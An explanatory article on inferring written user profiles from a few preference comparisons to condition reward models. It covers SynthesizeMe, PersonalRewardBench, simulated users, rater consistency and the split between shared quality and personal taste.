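# Inferring written user profiles from a few preference choices to condition reward models

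## What does it mean to condition a reward model on a written user profile?

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score that estimates how much people would prefer it to other answers. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft replies. Most reward models estimate the preferences of people in general. Conditioning one on a written user profile means adding a description of one person's preferences, in ordinary language, to its input alongside the prompt and answer. The score then estimates how much that person would like the answer. An example of a profile is "Wants a direct recommendation rather than a list of options, and dislikes jokes." Papers also call such a profile a persona, a user summary or a value profile.

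Users could write these descriptions themselves, but Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that most people are poor at writing instructions for language models, and some could not put their preferences into words at all. Their method, SynthesizeMe, instead infers the profile from the user's past choices between pairs of answers.

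### Comparisons, scores and judges

The raw material is the comparison. A user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the system records the prompt, both answers and the winner. To turn such records into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

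Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function σ turns the difference between them into a predicted probability that A wins. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%. A difference of 3 gives about 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

A reward model's prediction of which option a user prefers depends only on the difference between the options' scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one reward function that scores two options at 100 and 50, and another that scores them at 50 and 0. Both make the same prediction. A score of 50 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for different users are not directly comparable.

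*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models are usually built. A language model converts the prompt x and the answer y into a list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score r(x, y). Training adjusts the whole model to reduce −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over many recorded comparisons. This penalty is small when the winner has a much higher score and large when the loser does.

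A shared reward model makes the same prediction for every user, even when users disagree. Suppose that 70 of 100 users prefer a short answer and 30 prefer a long one. The model fits these data best with a score difference of about 0.85, since σ(0.85) is about 0.7. This describes the group accurately, but the model predicts "short" for each person and is wrong for the same 30 people every time. If the group splits evenly, the best score difference is zero and the model can't predict which answer anyone prefers.

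Conditioning replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y | z), where z is information about the user. The formula and the training penalty don't change, but the same two answers can now receive different scores for different people. With the profile "likes short answers", a short answer might score 2 and a long one 1, which gives the short answer a 73% chance of being preferred. With "likes long, detailed answers", the scores might be 0.5 and 2, and that chance falls to 18%.

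The profile is one possible form of z. Others are the user's past comparisons, placed unsummarised in the model's input, and a user embedding, which is a learned list of numbers that represents the user inside the model. Ryan and colleagues argue for text because people can read a profile, move it from one language model to another, and use it with commercial models that outsiders can access only by sending them text.

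A language model can also score answers as a judge, which means it is given the prompt and two answers and asked which is better, without being trained for the task. The standard judge in Ryan and colleagues' experiments reasons in writing before it chooses. Developers train generative reward models on preference data, as they do conventional reward models, but generative ones also write out their reasoning before they score. A judge or a generative reward model can use the profile in that written reasoning. In a conventional reward model, the profile changes the internal calculations in ways nobody sees.

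### The task

Ryan and colleagues formalize the problem by giving each user u a reward function R_u, which nobody observes. Researchers instead observe a set of comparisons between two answers, each labeled +1 if the first answer has the higher R_u and −1 if the second does. Ryan and colleagues split these comparisons into a history and a set of target comparisons. The method can use the history, which typically has 5 to 15 comparisons, but the targets stay hidden until the test.

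An adaptation step then produces a reward function for this user:

R̂_u = Adapt(history of u; Ω)

Ω stands for everything all users share, such as the model's weights and the wording of its instructions. With written profiles, adaptation means that a language model turns the user's history into a written profile, and a reward model or judge scores new answers with r(x, y | profile). The same language model may do both, or different models may be used.

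The measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of target comparisons in which the reward model scores the user's actual choice higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't measure how strongly the user felt or how confident the model was.

This formal definition differs slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a user always picks the answer with the higher reward, but under Bradley-Terry a user picks the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time when the two scores differ by 1. If people choose this way, even a scorer that used the exact R_u would predict only 73% of choices on such pairs correctly.

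### A user with six comparisons

Consider an invented user, Petra, who has made six choices.

| Prompt | Answer Petra chose | Answer Petra rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 45 words: "your body learns to spot the germ" | 170 words: "antigen-presenting cells" |
| What is inflation? | 30 words: "prices go up" | 140 words: "aggregate demand" |
| Why does bread rise? | 35 words: "yeast makes gas" | 120 words: "anaerobic fermentation" |
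| Does my lease survive a sale? | 50 words: "the new owner takes it over" | 190 words: "successor in title" |
| How do I treat a sprained ankle? | 40 words: "put ice on it" | 150 words: "cryotherapy" |
| What did the court decide? | 55 words: "the firm has to pay" | 160 words: "liable in damages" |

"Likes short answers" and "likes plain words" each account for all six of Petra's choices. She then asks what a black hole is. One answer is 160 words long and has no technical terms, while the other is 40 words long and uses "event horizon" and "Schwarzschild radius" without explaining them. The two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about which answer she will prefer, and nothing in her history favours one description over the other.

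The attribution problem is that a choice shows which answer the user preferred, but not which feature of it made them prefer it. Ryan and colleagues distinguish content (what an answer says) from presentation (how it says it), and note that without further feedback a comparison does not reveal which of them determined the choice. Petra's case is harder because length and vocabulary are both presentation. Alternatively, the rejected answers may have been so padded and muddled that nearly anyone would have rejected them, in which case the six choices contain no information about Petra in particular.

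The other difficulty is data scarcity. Suppose a language model considers 100 features of answers, none of which matters to Petra, and each feature is equally likely to appear in either answer of a pair, independently of the other pairs. Each feature then has a 1 in 32 chance of lining up with all six of her choices, either as something she always likes or as something she always dislikes, so about three of the 100 will fit her history perfectly by accident. With 15 comparisons, the expected number falls below 0.01.

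More data corrects accidents of this kind, but it does not reveal which feature the user cares about if the features keep appearing together. Sixty more choices between short plain answers and long technical ones would support Petra's two descriptions equally, whereas a few choices between long plain answers and short technical ones could distinguish them. How much we can learn from a history therefore depends on which pairs the user saw as well as how many.

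Features of answers do correlate in real data. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared the answers of four chatbots. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would choose it, and longer answers were also more specific, flattering and friend-like. Participants ranked chatbots given a description of the user as an instruction below an ordinary one, but those chatbots also wrote the shortest answers, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for length. They could make this adjustment because they had about 2,000 trials, but no such regression is possible for one person with seven comparisons.

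Asking users why they chose a response gives further evidence about the cause of the choice but does not settle it. For the dataset behind that experiment, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had participants rate statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". The ratings tracked how well participants thought the chosen response had done on the same attribute, but agreed only weakly with what they had called important in an earlier survey. The researchers suggest that the conversation, the model or the design of the task may explain the weak agreement.

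### Real users: Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Most of the evidence on inferred profiles comes from two collections of human choices. One is from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. Ryan and colleagues used a release with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. Most visitors voted very few times, and many came to test the models with puzzles.

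In late 2023, for the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant was meant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant never saw. The best-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message. Because length can sway ratings, the researchers instructed every model to stay within 50 words.

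Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from these two sources. In PRISM, they paired every answer in a turn with every other, so four rated answers yield six comparisons, and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. They then applied three filters to both collections.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena: comparisons (users) | PRISM: comparisons (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
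| Users with at least five comparisons | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Personalisable prompts and answers | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The first number in the PRISM column, 68,371, equals the number of individually rated answers in the original dataset, so the drop to the next row probably doesn't show how many comparisons were lost. The paper also gives the final number of PRISM users as 723, which it uses to reach its total of 854.

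The user filter removes people with fewer than five comparisons because they have too few to supply both a history and a test. The next filter uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. It should reject a request to sort seven numbers but keep a request to explain gravity to a small child. The researchers labelled 100 examples by hand to tune and check this filter, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

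The last filter used five language models as judges. Each judged every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the researchers removed pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that when the judges are unanimous, either one answer is plainly broken or the user clicked the wrong button. This makes the benchmark hard by design. Unpersonalised judges score only a little above 50% on it, partly because the pairs they find easy are gone, and 60% accuracy here is weak evidence of accuracy on everyday traffic. Disagreement among judges is an imperfect sign of personal taste, because judges will also split over two answers of nearly equal merit.

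About 1% of the Chatbot Arena users remain, with a median of 7 comparisons each, along with about half of the PRISM users, with a median of 22. The median PRISM user's history is less informative than 22 separate choices would be, because the comparisons come from only five conversations and several may involve the same four answers. Someone who rated A above B and B above C must also have rated A above C, so the third comparison adds no new choice.

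Ryan and colleagues assigned 40% of users to training, 10% to validation (for choosing settings) and 50% to testing. In the final data, these groups contain 23, 19 and 89 people for Chatbot Arena and 280, 65 and 378 for PRISM. They then sorted each user's conversations by time and used the first half of the comparisons to build the profile, the next 20% to check it, and the last 30% as the targets. A typical Chatbot Arena user's profile is therefore built from three or four choices, checked on one or two and tested on about two.

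The Chatbot Arena test set is small, so its error bars are wide. Its 89 users have about ten comparisons each on average, and 30% of these are targets, or roughly 270 in total. At an accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points. Ryan and colleagues report similar intervals, about ±4 points for judges and ±5 to 6 for trained reward models. On PRISM, which has nearly ten times as many targets, the intervals are ±1.2 and ±1.7 points respectively. A three-point gap between two methods on Chatbot Arena may therefore be due to chance.

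### Simulated users: UF-P and PersonalLLM

Many experiments avoid the shortage of human data by using simulated users, which are artificial raters whose preferences are set by a rule or by another model. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues said they built simulated users because realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale.

They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with separate scores for several attributes. Their dataset UF-P-2 has two users, one who always picks the answer with the higher helpfulness score and one who always picks the answer with the higher honesty score. UF-P-4 adds a user who chooses by instruction following and another who chooses by truthfulness. The researchers then removed pairs on which all users agreed. In UF-P-2 this leaves only pairs on which the two users choose opposite answers, so a shared reward model must be right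 for one of them and wrong for the other, and its accuracy is 50%. It also means that any single comparison is enough to tell the two users apart, which is not the case with Petra's history. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, each history contains four comparisons, and the same two or four users appear in training and in testing.

PersonalLLM offers much more variety. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight answers to each from strong language models, so that few answers would be plainly bad. They scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum:

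R_i(x, y) = w_1·RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10·RM_10(x, y)

Each new set of weights defines a new simulated user, so the supply is unlimited. The researchers compared these users with the common alternative, in which a model is given a short character sketch and scores answers as that person might. Among the weight-based users, one answer won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% among the users based on character sketches. The researchers present their users as a test bed for developing methods and do not claim that they closely resemble human beings.

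The main advantage of simulation is that the cause of every choice is known. Wang and colleagues could reverse some of the choices in a history, work out from the users' rules which target answer should now win, and check whether a model's prediction changed to match. This test can't be run on PRISM participants, because the rules behind their choices aren't known. A simulated user in UF-P has a true profile that fits in a phrase, such as "prefers the more honest answer", so an inferred profile can be compared with it directly. But a PersonalLLM user has ten exact weights and no known description in words, so an inferred profile can be tested only by how well it predicts the user's choices.

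It is uncertain how far success with simulated users carries over to people. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics and self-description, and rank the same four conversations the person had ranked. Across the whole group, the simulated rankings of the four chatbots almost matched the human ones, with a correlation of 0.99. They were much less accurate for individuals, matching the real participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite in 68.8%. The simulated users in UF-P and PersonalLLM do not represent particular people as these did, so the size of the gap does not carry over to those datasets.

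## How much of a rater's choice is personal taste?

A profile can help a reward model predict someone's choice even if that person chose the answer nearly everyone would have chosen. To separate this from individual preference, we can split a user's margin, the score they give answer A minus the score they give answer B, into two parts:

margin for user u = s(A, B) + t_u(A, B)

Shared quality, s, is the average margin across the population. Personal taste, t_u, is this user's stable departure from that average. The Bradley-Terry model also includes noise. The user picks A with probability σ(s + t_u), as if a new random amount were added to the margin s + t_u at each choice and the user picked A whenever the total was above zero.

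Suppose A is better by common standards, with s = 1.0. A user with no special taste picks A 73% of the time. Another user dislikes something about A, such as its bullet points, and has a personal term of −1.5. This lowers the margin to −0.5 and the chance of picking A to 38%.

The second user usually picks B but picks A more than a third of the time, so we can infer little from one choice about which kind of user made it. Someone with this dislike is about 2.3 times as likely to pick B as someone without it (62% against 27%). If one user in ten has it, a single choice of B raises the probability that the user has it from 10% to about 20%, and it takes three such choices to raise it above 50%.

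The split also depends on the population. If everyone in a dataset dislikes bullet points, the dislike belongs to s, and a profile that mentions it adds nothing.

### What accuracy misses and what it wrongly credits

Pairwise accuracy reflects personal taste only when taste changes the predicted winner. If the shared margin stays at 1.0 and half of the users have a personal term of +1.5 and half −1.5, a shared model predicts A for everyone and is right 65% of the time, while a model given each user's taste is right 77% of the time. With personal terms of +0.5 and −0.5, both models predict A for everyone and score 72%, even though one group picks A 82% of the time and the other 62%.

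Accuracy can also rise when a profile contains no personal taste. Suppose a judge overrates elaborate answers and is given pairs in which a clear answer A competes with an elaborate but muddled answer B. Raters have a shared margin of 1.0 in favour of A, but the judge picks B and is right 27% of the time. Adding "values clear, accurate answers" to any rater's profile would lead the judge to pick A and raise its accuracy on these pairs to 73%.

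Inferred profiles contain many sentences of this kind. When Ryan and colleagues clustered the profiles that SynthesizeMe wrote for Chatbot Arena users, the largest clusters were "Analytical Depth" (93 profiles), "Structured Information" (82), "Curious Learner" (79) and "Accuracy and Precision" (73). "Humor and Playfulness" had 8. In their basic instruction, they ask the profile writer for the person's preferences and anything else we might know about them, but not for how the person differs from other users. The cluster names don't prove that the profiles are generic, because some people care about accuracy more than others, but we need to compare a profile's benefit with what a model could achieve using only the preferences of the whole population.

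### A reward model with no information about the user

Ryan and colleagues trained such models by fine-tuning Llama language models of three sizes (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) on comparisons from each collection, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and no information about who had made each choice. They then trained versions that also received SynthesizeMe's profiles, with or without a selection of the user's past comparisons. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on the target comparisons.

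| | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Judge, best version of SynthesizeMe | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with profiles | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
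| Fine-tuned, with profiles and past comparisons | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

The unpersonalised reward model beats the best SynthesizeMe judge of the same size by 6 to 14 points. Adding profiles to the reward model changes its accuracy by −1.2 to +0.7 points, and adding past comparisons as well changes it by −2.5 to +1.4 points. All of these changes are within the error bars.

Stronger judges narrow the gap on Chatbot Arena. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 68.1% there without user information and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe's prompts. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google may have tuned the model on the public Arena data. On PRISM, the best of the other judges they tried, GPT-4o-mini with SynthesizeMe's prompts, reached 58.9%, below all three reward models.

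These results weaken a common argument that profiles must capture individual taste because they make a prompted judge more accurate. Knowing what the raters as a group prefer improved accuracy by 9 to 15 points over the plain judge, while SynthesizeMe improved it by 0.5 to 8 points. All of SynthesizeMe's gain could therefore come from telling the judge what these raters tend to like, although we can't tell from the table whether it does.

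Personal taste may still be important despite these results. The reward model was trained on the same population it was tested on, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. Ryan and colleagues describe these as all the comparisons except the test users' targets, so they would have included the test users' own histories, mixed anonymously with everyone else's. A developer with a new group of users has no such data, and may find a profile useful even if most of it is true of the whole group.

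The reward model may also have had too few examples to learn how a profile should change a score. Only 18% of the Arena training comparisons and 59% of the PRISM ones came with a profile, because the other users had too little data. The error bars are also wide enough that a real gain of three or four points on Chatbot Arena could have gone undetected, though a gain that large would be harder to miss on PRISM.

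A model given "no user information" still receives the conversation. In the PRISM part of the benchmark, 92% of the conversations have several turns, and the earlier turns contain the user's words and a reply from the chatbot the user rated best. A model can infer part of the user's taste from these turns without a profile.

### What the consensus filter removes

Agreement between people on the same pair of answers would be the most direct measure of shared quality. Chatbot Arena and PRISM can't provide it because users wrote their own prompts and hardly ever judged the same pair. The consensus filter in PersonalRewardBench instead uses agreement among five language-model judges.

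Removing one-sided pairs from a benchmark makes personalisation look more valuable. In a hypothetical benchmark, half of the pairs have a shared margin of 3 and half 0.2. On every pair, personal taste adds 1 to the margin for half of the users and subtracts 1 for the rest. A shared model scores 74% and a perfectly personalised one 83%. If we drop the pairs with a shared margin of 3, the shared model scores 54% and the personalised one 73%, so the advantage doubles from about 9.5 points to 19 even though users' tastes are the same. Filtering therefore makes taste easier to detect, but makes the benchmark worse for estimating how much a profile would help with everyday requests.

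The filter also removes pairs on which language models agree, rather than pairs on which people agree, so it may keep pairs where people share a preference that the judges lack. The fine-tuned reward models are evidence of this, since they predict 62% to 71% of choices on the pairs kept as controversial without knowing the user. The filter may also exaggerate their lead over the judges. Llama-3.3-70B was both one of the five filtering judges and one of the models tested, so the pairs it could most easily have predicted had already been removed.

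Some strong personal taste probably disappears too. When all five judges prefer A and the user picked B, the choice may be a slip, but it may also reflect an unusual and firmly held preference from which we could learn a lot about the user.

The examples left after filtering are hard to score automatically. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models and judges match average human ratings less closely when answers are of similar quality or when annotators disagree. Low accuracy on a filtered benchmark may therefore mean that the scorer is poor at judging such cases in general, regardless of what it knows about the user.

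### How often do people repeat their own choices?

The less consistently people choose, the more of their choices even a perfect scorer would miss. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most relevant measurement of this consistency. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, a model wrote one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

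The raters preferred the same answer again in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so a forced choice might give a somewhat higher figure. With 75 pairs, the margin of error is about ±11 points, and probably more because the pairs came from ten people.

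If users repeat their choices 68% of the time, the highest attainable accuracy in predicting those choices is between 68% and 80%, depending on how the noise is spread across pairs. If a user picks A with probability p each time, independently, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every pair is equally noisy, a repeat rate of 68% means that p is 0.8 and the limit is 80%. If users are instead perfectly consistent on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the repeat rate is still 68%, but the limit is also 68%.

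If the same range held for Chatbot Arena, the unpersonalised reward model would already be within about 12 points of the limit and might have reached it. That assumption is doubtful because the tasks differ and the consensus filter tends to select close calls, on which people are probably less consistent.

The same experiment tested how well shared preferences predict individual choices. The researchers fitted a single set of weights for all participants to twelve features of each pair, then tested the model on people who were not in the training data. Longer answers with more headings scored higher, and answers that assumed too much about the user scored lower. On 291 pairs with a strong preference, the model predicted 72.8% of choices, or 67.0% without the three features that concern stored facts. The researchers describe 72.8% as close to the 73.9% repeat rate. By the calculation above,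 however, the limit for strong preferences could be anywhere from 74% to 85%, so individual taste could account for between 1 and 12 points.

Raters can be inconsistent for several reasons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use decades of survey research to distinguish people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who form a preference on the spot, based on whatever seems important at that moment. In the second case, the choice reveals something about what the person cares about but may not carry over to a new context. They argue that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising models to them.

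Consistent choices don't always reflect personal taste either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". This annotator's choices would be stable and different from other people's, so the formula would count the difference as personal taste, even though clearer instructions might remove it.

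People can also fail to notice that a recorded choice isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to choose between two answers and then justify their choice, but in 200 cases showed them the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. This is a reason to be wary of the explanations users give for single choices, though it doesn't measure how often people change their minds.

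Noise damages a profile much more than it damages a shared reward model. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the choices in a large training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because thousands of other comparisons outweighed the errors. A typical Arena profile is inferred from three or four choices. If each of four choices has an 80% chance of matching what the user would usually pick, the chance that all four match is 41%.

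### Do raters fall into a few groups?

Taste that departs from the average may still be common to many people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, investigated this with a measure that leaves out shared quality. They trained one language model to predict ratings from the item alone and another to predict them from the item plus information about the rater. Each model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable rater information is then:

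information = loss without rater information − loss with rater information

Both models learn from the same population, so learning what most raters think lowers both losses, and the effect cancels out. The measure also captures mild tastes that change a probability without changing the predicted winner.

On four large datasets, using some of a rater's past ratings significantly improved predictions of that rater's other ratings. The PRISM results were similar but less certain, since only about 8,000 comparisons were available. These findings are compatible with the null result for profiles in fine-tuned reward models, because the large datasets cover toxic language, hate speech, political opinion and moral judgment, on which people may differ more than they do over chatbot answers.

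To look for groups of raters, Sorensen and colleagues took 100 inferred profiles at random and had the trained model predict how a person with each profile would rate every item. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best explained everyone's past ratings when each rater was assigned to the profile that fitted them best. They assigned new raters to groups in the same way and tested how well the group's profile predicted their remaining ratings. The method does not require raters to have seen the same items, so it suits data like PRISM.

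On DICES, a dataset of judgments about whether chatbot conversations are harmful, sorting raters into two groups with a shared profile each preserved 60% of the information that the model could extract from each rater's own examples. One profile described high tolerance for offensive language and the other described sensitivity to potential harm. On OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to an American opinion survey, two groups preserved 51%. These groups largely matched liberals and conservatives, although the method had no access to political affiliation. With eight groups, accuracy on both datasets was about the same as with individual profiles.

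For such data, a profile mainly serves to identify the user's group. Choosing among eight descriptions requires far less evidence than writing a new one, which matters when a history contains only a few comparisons.

On the other two large datasets, hate speech and ValuePrism (a collection of moral judgments), the groups kept at least 20% of the information but predicted much less well than individual profiles. Sorensen and colleagues can't easily tell whether the method failed to find good groups or the variation is harder to sort. The ValuePrism result is also weak evidence about people, because each "rater" was a value, right or duty, such as individual liberty. On PRISM, the group descriptions contrasted raters who like simplicity with raters who like nuance and completeness, but there was too little data to estimate firmly how many groups chatbot users form.

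### Describing only what is personal

Some numerical methods already contain the split between shared quality and personal taste. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build on reward factorisation, in which several reward functions φ_k are common to everyone and each user has their own weights w_u,k for them. If w̄_k is the average weight across users, we can rewrite the user's reward as:

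r_u(x, y) = Σ w̄_k φ_k(x, y) + Σ (w_u,k − w̄_k) φ_k(x, y)

The first sum is the same for everyone, and the second contains only this user's departures from the average weights. Suppose φ_1 rewards formality and φ_2 rewards conciseness, with average weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has departures of +0.3 and −0.3, which means they care more about formality and less about conciseness than average.

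Written profiles for reward models don't appear to separate a user's personal taste from preferences most people share. SynthesizeMe's profiles describe what the user likes, whether or not everyone else likes it too. The closest methods come from personalised text generation, which aims to write for a user rather than score answers. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) uses a language model to compare a user with selected other users and summarise the differences, then uses the summary to guide the generated text. Selecting the other users is part of the method because the differences depend on who the user is compared with.

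Later work questions two parts of this procedure. *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) objects that such methods usually fix in advance the ways users can differ, so it has the model choose and define them itself. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) argues that a written summary may leave out important distinctions, so it represents the differences as learned numbers instead. Neither method was built to condition a reward model.

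A profile writer that sees only one user's history can't tell which preferences are unusual, even if told to "describe only what is unusual about this user." Petra's preference for short, plain answers, for example, might be nearly universal. A fine-tuned shared reward model could provide a comparison by predicting her choices in advance. If it gave each choice a 95% chance, the profile writer would have almost nothing personal to explain, but if it gave each one 30%, her preference would be worth recording.

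## How do generate-and-verify methods write a profile from a few comparisons?

A language model can usually generate several explanations for a user's choices, but a profile helps only if it contains one that also holds for new choices. Generate-and-verify methods have the model propose explanations, use them to predict choices the user has already made, and keep those that predict correctly. SynthesizeMe applies this idea to reward models.

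### The SynthesizeMe algorithm

Ryan and colleagues divide a user's history into building comparisons, from which the model proposes explanations, and validation comparisons, which test them. In plain pseudocode, the method is:

```
EXPLAIN(comparisons, profile)
    kept = nothing
    for each comparison:
        show the model the prompt, both answers and the profile (if any)
        the model reasons about the user, then guesses which answer won
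        if the guess is right, add the comparison and reasoning to kept
    return kept

SEARCH(profile)
    repeat 10 times:
        candidate = EXPLAIN(random subset of building comparisons, profile)
        score = the judge's accuracy on the validation comparisons
                when its prompt contains the candidate and the profile
    return the candidate with the highest score

1. reasoning = SEARCH(no profile)
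2. profile   = one call to the model, which describes the user from reasoning
3. examples  = SEARCH(profile)
4. give the profile and the examples to the judge or reward model
```

The model has to guess before it is shown which answer the user chose, because a language model that has already seen the winner can produce a plausible reason for either answer. The instruction is to write one to three speculations about the user's preferences or character, with a note that it's fine to be wrong.

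A candidate is a set of past comparisons together with the reasoning that led to correct guesses. The judge reads these as worked examples and then predicts the user's choices in the validation comparisons. Ryan and colleagues found that more trials improved accuracy but took longer, and settled on ten. The final prompt can also include up to four past comparisons without any reasoning.

### A run on Petra's choices

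Suppose Petra's questions about vaccines, inflation, bread and her lease are the building comparisons, and her questions about the ankle and the court decision are the validation comparisons. She chose the short, plain answer every time. The model has no information about her yet and might guess as follows.

| Question | Model's guess | Its reasoning | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Short answer | "Not a specialist, so prefers everyday words" | Yes |
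| Inflation | Long answer | "Wants the economics in depth" | No |
| Bread | Short answer | "Asked in passing and wants a quick reply" | Yes |
| Lease | Long answer | "A legal question needs detail" | No |

Two explanations remain, and a random subset may contain either, both or neither. A judge that reads only the vaccine explanation correctly picks the plainer answers about the ankle and the court. A judge that reads only the bread explanation picks the shorter answers, which are also correct, and a judge that reads both explanations gets both questions right too. These three candidates tie, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. The profile will probably mention everyday words if the search chooses the vaccine candidate, and short answers if it chooses the bread candidate. As we saw with the question about black holes, these profiles can lead to opposite predictions.

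Suppose the profile is "likes short answers". In the search for examples, the model guesses the inflation and lease choices correctly by using the profile to pick the shorter answer. Both comparisons can then be used as examples, but the reasoning attached to them only repeats the profile, so it isn't new evidence.

The first search also discards the choices that the model predicts incorrectly. Without information about the user, the model mostly predicts what people in general would like, and the search keeps an explanation only when that prediction matches the user's choice. Petra's choices about inflation and her lease are better evidence of how she differs from that prediction, but they add no explanation to her profile. The loss may be large on PersonalRewardBench, where the unpersonalised Llama judges predict only 52% to 57% of choices correctly. At that rate, the three or four comparisons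 used to build a typical Chatbot Arena user's profile yield about two explanations.

With so few explanations, ten trials don't produce ten different candidates. Ryan and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so the same comparison and instructions should produce the same guess and explanation each time. Two surviving explanations can form only three non-empty sets.

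SynthesizeMe also never tests one profile against another or drops a profile that makes predictions worse. It uses the validation comparisons to select explanations before it writes the profile, and to select examples once the profile is fixed.

The choice of profile can matter a lot. Ryan and colleagues print the profiles that ten models wrote for one PRISM user. The profile from the 3-billion-parameter Llama describes a preference for comprehensive discussion, while the one from the 8-billion-parameter Llama describes a preference for useful answers over elaborate or overly detailed ones. At least one of these would mislead a judge choosing between a long answer and a short one, but SynthesizeMe would accept either.

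### Tuning the instruction that produces the profile

The single call that writes the profile depends heavily on its instruction, so Ryan and colleagues tune that instruction automatically. They use DSPy, a programming framework in which developers specify the inputs and outputs of a language-model program and let software improve the prompts. Its MIPROv2 optimiser uses both instructions drafted by a language model and worked examples, which here are profiles written for users in the training group.

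The optimiser generates 20 candidate instructions and 20 candidate sets of examples, then tries 30 combinations. To score a combination, it writes profiles for the validation users and measures how much they raise the judge's accuracy on those users' target comparisons, relative to a judge without user information. Ryan and colleagues run this optimisation only on PRISM and reuse the resulting instruction on Chatbot Arena. Later users need only the finished instruction, so the optimisation does not have to be repeated for them.

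This stage uses much more data than verifying any single user's explanations does. The 65 PRISM validation users have roughly 450 target comparisons in total, while the median PRISM user has about four validation comparisons. However, the optimiser scores only predictive accuracy, so it does not penalise a false or irrelevant statement unless that statement changes a prediction.

The tuned instructions contain some strange material as a result. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is instructed to imagine that it is a detective who needs the profile to solve a series of eerie events. One worked example in its instructions gives the user an age range, although nothing in the preceding reasoning is about age. A model that imitates this example may learn to invent biographical details.

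The instruction for the 70-billion-parameter Llama has a more serious flaw. It tells the model to write about the user's interest in art, social justice and environmental issues, and to acknowledge the user's "struggles with pessimism and hopelessness". These details presumably came from one or more training users, but the instruction applies them to every user.

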